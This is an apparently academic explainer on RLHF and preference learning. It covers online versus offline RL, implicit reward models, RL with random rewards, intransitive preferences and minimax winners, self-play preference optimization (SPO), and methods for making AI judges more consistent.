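The two-word result is more informative than the ROUGE-L result. The reward model never saw the hidden summaries, so it may have learned ROUGE-L badly, and a bad reward model would remove reinforcement learning's advantage under most other explanations too. But shortening the summaries to two words makes planning easier and also gives a token-by-token reward fewer chances to be wrong.

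The theory also implies that the advantage should disappear once there are enough comparisons to determine the right policy everywhere. The team varied the amount of data and found a roughly constant advantage of 10 to 12 points. It suggests that even the full dataset is far too small for the gap to close. That is plausible, but nobody has yet observed the gap closing as predicted.

### The comparison with inverse RL

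Swamy traces this argument to a classical one for inverse RL, that a reward function is often simpler than the behavior it produces. In both settings, learning a reward first narrows the search for a policy. A robot also practices to learn how to recover from its mistakes, but a language model only adds tokens to a text, so it has nothing to discover about its environment, and it normally can't delete a bad token. Sampling helps it find a good policy for the reward model without adding information about what people want.

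The contrast is greatest for a single short reply, because in a conversation or a task with software tools, the model gets new information from the user or the environment. Swamy and his co-authors expect online training to have a larger advantage on such tasks because they require longer planning, but their experiment does not test this.

### A rival account and later evidence

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) reject the idea that implicit rewards are less accurate because the model has to learn to write good replies as well as judge them. They prove that an implicit reward can rank every correct reply above every incorrect one while the policy hardly ever writes a correct one. If β is 1 and correct replies must have a reward 1 higher than incorrect ones, the probability of a correct reply need not rise by more than a factor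 of e, so a probability that started at one in a million could stay below three in a million.

Their experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a network that visit every point exactly once. These cycles are easy to check but can be very hard to find. A Pythia model with 1 billion parameters learned to tell correct cycles from incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy using its implicit reward, but it could not write any correct cycles itself. An ordinary reward model was 98.0% accurate at telling them apart.

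Razin and colleagues argue that implicit rewards depend too much on the exact words. Raising the reward of one reply may not change the reward of a paraphrase, or may lower it. In tests on six language models, implicit rewards were less accurate than ordinary reward models on paraphrased or translated replies, but did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

This undermines Swamy's explanation of why ordinary reward models predict preferences better, but it does less damage to his case for RL. If a model can recognize correct cycles but can't write them, training it as an implicit reward hasn't given the user a useful policy. RL might not produce one either, because a policy that never writes a correct cycle never receives the reward for one.

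Later studies suggest that the results depend on model size and task. *Aletheia* (2026) compares training methods for models that judge computer code. GRPO, an online RL algorithm, beat offline DPO by 23.27 points for models with 1.5 billion parameters, but by only 6.65 points for models with 14 billion. Swamy's experiments used small models, so they may overstate the advantage of online RL. However, *Aletheia* studied a different task, and its GRPO models learned from verifiable rewards rather than from a model of human preferences.

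In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained to judge its own answers had limited success as a judge and did not improve the policy. The main experiments used a 32-billion-parameter judge, and the paper concludes that the judge needs to be more capable than the policy. Swamy, by contrast, found that a larger reward model hardly helps. The findings probably differ because hard mathematical answers are much more difficult to check than short summaries.

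### Training on random rewards

A higher score after RL does not prove that the model learned anything from the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, using GRPO with randomly assigned rewards. Its score on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues, including Swamy, responded in July 2025 with their post on random rewards.

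Random rewards should have no effect on average. RL moves the policy in the direction of the *policy gradient*, the average of r · ∇log π(y) over the policy's own replies. If r is a coin flip worth 0 or 1, it is independent of y, so the average is ½ · E[∇log π(y)]. This is half the gradient of the sum of all the reply probabilities, which is zero because the sum is always 1. Single updates still change the policy, but the changes should cancel out over many runs.

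The team compared four algorithms on Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

- RLOO compares each reply's reward with the average reward of the other replies to the same prompt. It gives an unbiased estimate of the policy gradient.
- REBEL trains the policy so that changes in its log probabilities match differences in reward. It approximates a version of the policy gradient known as the natural gradient.
- PPO limits, or *clips*, the benefit of moving a reply's probability too far in one update, which can bias the estimate.
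- GRPO also clips, and it divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group of replies.

Under RLOO and REBEL, performance stayed flat with random rewards and improved only with correct ones. Under PPO and GRPO, random rewards changed performance considerably in either direction. GRPO improved the model in one run and made it worse in another that differed only in the random seed. The results favor REBEL, which six of the post's seven authors had helped develop, but RLOO, which comes from other researchers, also behaved as the theory predicts.

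In a simpler test without language, the team used a two-armed bandit, a choice between two options, and gave both options the same average reward. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, had no bias toward either option, while GRPO drifted toward the one the policy already chose more often.

Shao and colleagues also attribute the effect to clipping, and they identify a behavior that clipping may have strengthened. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing code without running it, and its answers to these problems are more often correct when it writes code this way. Training with random rewards raised the share of such answers from 65% to over 90%. The same training often failed to help Llama and OLMo models, possibly because they had no equally useful behavior to strengthen.

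*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gains mainly to benchmark problems in Qwen's training data. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. It never did so on a benchmark released after the model. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that the model could not have memorized. Correct rewards produced steady gains on these problems, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement.

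These explanations are partly compatible. Clipping can strengthen the model's existing habits, which on MATH-500 may include recalling answers as well as writing code. The arithmetic test supports memorization but doesn't rule out the coding habit, because writing code may help less with plain calculation. Neither account explains why GRPO's effect changed direction between runs in Oertell and colleagues' experiment. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing RL methods on several model families and running a control with random or incorrect rewards.

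## What to do when people's preferences conflict

In lecture 24, Swamy shows how two-stage RLHF and DPO go wrong when no single set of scores can explain the raters' choices, and he proposes a game between two policies as the remedy.

### Preferences that run in a circle

The example in the Carnegie Mellon University notes has three raters and three responses: rock, paper and scissors. Each rater compares only one pair. The first prefers rock to scissors, the second prefers paper to rock, and the third prefers scissors to paper. No rater is inconsistent, but their combined preferences are *intransitive*. A reward model that matched all three would have to score rock above scissors, scissors above paper, and paper above rock, which is impossible.

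Preferences can form a circle even when no comparisons are missing. Suppose the first rater ranks the responses rock, scissors, paper; the second ranks them paper, rock, scissors; and the third ranks them scissors, paper, rock. Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three raters prefer rock to scissors, two prefer paper to rock, and two prefer scissors to paper. One person can also produce a circle by using different criteria for different pairs, for example by comparing two apples on color but an apple and an orange on sweetness.

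In this example, a single score does little harm. Each response wins once and loses once, so a Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score. If the reference policy picks them equally often, the policy after RLHF does too. Swamy uses a less symmetrical example to show the harm. The table gives the chance that raters prefer each response to each of the others, with 0.5 for a response against itself.

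| Response | Preferred to rock | Preferred to paper | Preferred to scissors | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Paper | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Scissors | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

For simplicity, Swamy uses the row sums as scores. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, standard RLHF then picks paper about 95% of the time and almost never picks rock. With β = 1, it picks paper about 44% of the time.

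The row sums are only a stand-in for a fitted reward model. If raters compare every pair equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit gives scores of about −0.42, 0.42 and 0. The order is the same as with the row sums, but the gaps are wider, so paper's share rises to about 98% with β at 0.1 and 48% with β at 1.

Swamy calls this concentration on one response *mode collapse*. It is hard to justify here because raters prefer rock to paper 70% of the time. A policy that always answered rock would win about 67% of comparisons against the policy that picks paper 95% of the time.

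### The minimax winner

Swamy instead looks for a policy that no other policy can beat. Two policies each produce a response, and the payoff to the first is 2P − 1, where P is the chance that raters prefer its response. The payoff is 1 for a certain win, 0 for an even contest and −1 for a certain loss. This is a zero-sum game, and its equilibrium strategy is the *minimax winner*.

In the example, the minimax winner picks rock and paper 5/12 of the time each, and scissors 1/6 of the time. Its average payoffs against the three fixed choices are:

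- against rock: 5/12 × 0 + 5/12 × (−0.4) + 1/6 × 1 = 0
- against paper: 5/12 × 0.4 + 5/12 × 0 + 1/6 × (−1) = 0
- against scissors: 5/12 × (−1) + 5/12 × 1 + 1/6 × 0 = 0

No single choice beats the minimax winner, so no mixture of choices can either. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) use the same matrix to prove that reward-based RLHF and DPO can both fail to find the minimax winner. The minimax winner picks rock and paper equally often, but the fitted score is higher for paper, so with a uniform reference policy both methods pick paper more often.

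The minimax winner is much older than RLHF. Germain Kreweras described it in 1965 and Peter Fishburn studied it in 1984, both in work on social choice, the theory of how to combine people's preferences into a decision. Social choice theorists call it a *maximal lottery*, and some machine learning researchers call it a von Neumann winner. A minimax winner always exists, even when preferences form a cycle. Swamy and colleagues also cite a 2016 consistency result by Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, which says that merging two populations with the same minimax winner does not change that winner. This is useful to a developer who wants to combine preference datasets.

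### One policy on both sides

The usual way to solve such a game is to train two policies against each other, which takes twice the memory and is often unstable. Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO) needs only one policy. Since one player's payoff is the negative of the other's, two players with the same strategy face the same problem. If they start out identical and use the same no-regret algorithm, they make the same update each round and stay identical. Another sample from the first policy can therefore replace the second player.

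For a language model, the procedure in lecture 24 is:

1. Train a *preference model* on human comparisons. It takes two responses and predicts the chance that raters prefer the first, so it can represent a circle. An AI judge can take its place.
2. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy.
3. Compare every pair of these responses with the preference model.
4. Use each response's win rate against the others as its reward in an ordinary RL update, then repeat with the new policy.

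In the rock-paper-scissors example, rock, paper and scissors have win rates of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 against a uniform starting policy. These are Swamy's row sums divided by three, so SPO's first update favors paper, as RLHF does. SPO then recalculates the win rates as the policy changes, while RLHF keeps the same scores throughout. Once paper becomes common, rock's win rate rises, and once rock becomes common, scissors starts to win. The policy can keep cycling, but its average over the whole run approaches the minimax winner.

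The main theorem covers only this average, so the last policy in a run may be far from the minimax winner. Swamy and colleagues point out that some no-regret algorithms also make the last policy converge. Around the same time, Munos and colleagues proposed *Nash learning from human feedback*, which targets a modified equilibrium for this reason. They tested it on summarizing documents, while Swamy and colleagues used simulated robots. Later researchers combined self-play with online versions of DPO and REBEL to train language models.

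### Tests with artificial preferences

The experiments in the 2024 paper, which Swamy also presents in chapter 6 of his thesis, use preferences generated by formulas instead of human raters. The team compared SPO with a method that keeps retraining a reward model on new comparisons. This is a stronger baseline than ordinary two-stage RLHF, because the method did worse when the team froze its reward model partway through training.

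The simplest test had three options and three groups of raters, whose sizes the team varied. Each algorithm trained for 50 million steps. SPO's choices, averaged over the whole run, almost exactly matched the minimax winner, while the reward-model method typically converged to a single option.

Another test used a simulated four-legged robot. A run lost to any run that ended in the 45-degree slice just ahead of it, so every direction lost to another. Runs also did better if they ended farther from the start, up to a distance of 10. By symmetry, the minimax winner should choose all directions equally often. During training, the robot's final positions traced circles with a radius of about 10. This fits the theory, but only on average, because the robot kept changing its preferred direction.

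The team also tested SPO where preferences were not circular. When the better run was the one with the higher true reward, SPO learned at least as fast as the reward-model method, using 1 million comparisons instead of 2.5 million. When the team reversed some preferences at random, SPO did about as well on some tasks and noticeably worse on others, probably because a reward model averages out noise. On a task that limited the reward in the last quarter of each run, SPO learned to collect more in the first three quarters, which the reward-model method often failed to do.

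### Majorities and minorities

According to the lecture notes, mode collapse can mean ignoring minority preferences. Swamy and colleagues claim that the minimax winner never "makes a significant portion of the population consistently unhappy". This is plausible when preferences are cyclic, but it does not always hold.

Suppose raters prefer one response to every other by 51 to 49. Social choice theorists call such a favorite a *Condorcet winner*. Any policy that sometimes gives a different response will lose, on average, to one that always gives the favorite. The minimax winner must therefore give the favorite every time, and the other 49% may never get what they want. Swamy and colleagues treat this result as an advantage, and prove that SPO finds a clear favorite unusually quickly.

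Standard RLHF can give the minority's preferred response more often than SPO does. With two responses and a 51 to 49 split, the Bradley-Terry scores differ by 0.04. If the reference policy uses both responses equally often, RLHF gives the favorite 51% of the time when β, the weight of the KL penalty, is 1, and about 60% of the time when β is 0.1. A similar penalty would make SPO give the minority's choice more often too, but its policy would then no longer be the minimax winner.

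Small errors in the data can also matter a lot. Swamy and colleagues object that a reward model may accidentally score one of two equally popular responses slightly higher, which makes the policy give that response almost always. The minimax winner has the same weakness when the developer estimates preferences from a sample. With 1,000 comparisons and a true split of 51 to 49, the less popular response has about a one in four chance of winning more comparisons, and the minimax winner would then always give it.

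Even when preferences form a circle, the minimax winner doesn't represent each group in proportion to its size, though it is hard to beat in a vote between policies. Suppose 60% of raters prefer rock to scissors, 30% prefer paper to rock, and 10% prefer scissors to paper, and each group has no view on the other pairs. By a formula in the 2024 paper, each response's share equals the size of the group that compares only the other two. The minimax winner therefore picks rock 10% of the time, paper 60% and scissors 30%. The largest group gets scissors, which it rejected, three times as often as rock.

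### AI judges that contradict themselves

Language models, which developers increasingly use as judges, can have circular preferences too. Swamy's two 2026 papers on this problem present methods that aim to make the judge more consistent and use self-play or a related game to handle the remaining contradictions.

In *Gained In Translation* (2026), Sutawika, Swamy and colleagues train a model to reason in languages with little training data. Their method, SP3F, first fine-tunes the model on answers translated from English. In the RL stage, the model writes eight answers to each question, and a judge compares every pair. The judge also sees an English reference answer, so it only has to decide which of the two answers is closer to the reference. Each answer's reward is its win rate plus automatic rewards for the correct result, format and language.

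SP3F averaged 61.9% accuracy across 18 languages and four benchmarks, compared with 55.9% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the developer's fine-tuned version of the same base model. The same training without the judge averaged 57.8%, so the judge added about four points. All of that gain came from the two mathematics benchmarks, and accuracy fell slightly on the other two.

Seeing the reference answer made the judge's preferences less circular and usually more accurate. When both answers had the wrong final result, the judge picked the one with correct reasoning 60% of the time, up from 47%. But when both had the right result, its accuracy fell from 81% to 77%. Sutawika and colleagues did not test a judge that scores each answer separately, so the experiment does not show how much self-play itself contributed. Pairwise judging also requires many comparisons. Eight answers form 28 pairs, so judging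 each pair in both orders takes 56 comparisons.

*Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) breaks the judgment into parts instead. The judge receives a checklist for each prompt and compares responses on one item at a time. In a test on 100 prompts, this made circular preferences less common than asking for one overall verdict, but did not eliminate them.

The symmetry argument behind SPO also fails when there are several criteria. Suppose one criterion always favors response A and another always favors B. If the opponent first commits to a policy and a criterion, the learner can copy that policy and win half the time. But if the learner has to commit first, the opponent can choose whichever criterion suits it. The learner's best strategy is to give A and B equally often, which guarantees it a win only a quarter of the time.

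PROSPER, a method from Zhang and colleagues, has the learner commit first and trains it on the checklist item where it does worst. A KL penalty keeps the opponent close to the reference policy and lets a formula give the opponent's best strategy, so there is still only one policy to train.

The team trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and compared PROSPER with RLCF, which combines the checklist scores into one reward. On 500 new prompts, the judge preferred the larger PROSPER model to the original about three-quarters of the time, and to the RLCF model about two-thirds of the time. This was the same judge that had trained it, but the model also improved on two benchmarks with a different judge:

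| 7B model | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.4 | 37.1 |
| RLCF | 42.5 | 41.4 |
| PROSPER with one overall verdict | 44.2 | 55.3 |
| PROSPER | 49.2 | 55.4 |

Separate checklist items helped on Arena-Hard but made almost no difference on AlpacaEval. The Arena-Hard result is weaker evidence because the team used that benchmark to choose how much training data to keep. Judging again took the most time, about 50 hours per training pass on 16 H100 chips, compared with about two hours to generate the responses.

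PROSPER's worst-case rule could protect minorities in a way that SPO does not. If each group of raters counted as a separate criterion, and one group always preferred A while the other always preferred B, the version of the rule without a penalty would give each response half the time. Group size would not matter, so a group with 1% of the raters would have as much influence as one with 99%. The developer would also need to know which group each rater belonged to. Zhang and colleagues apply the rule only to checklist items, so its use with real groups of people is untested.
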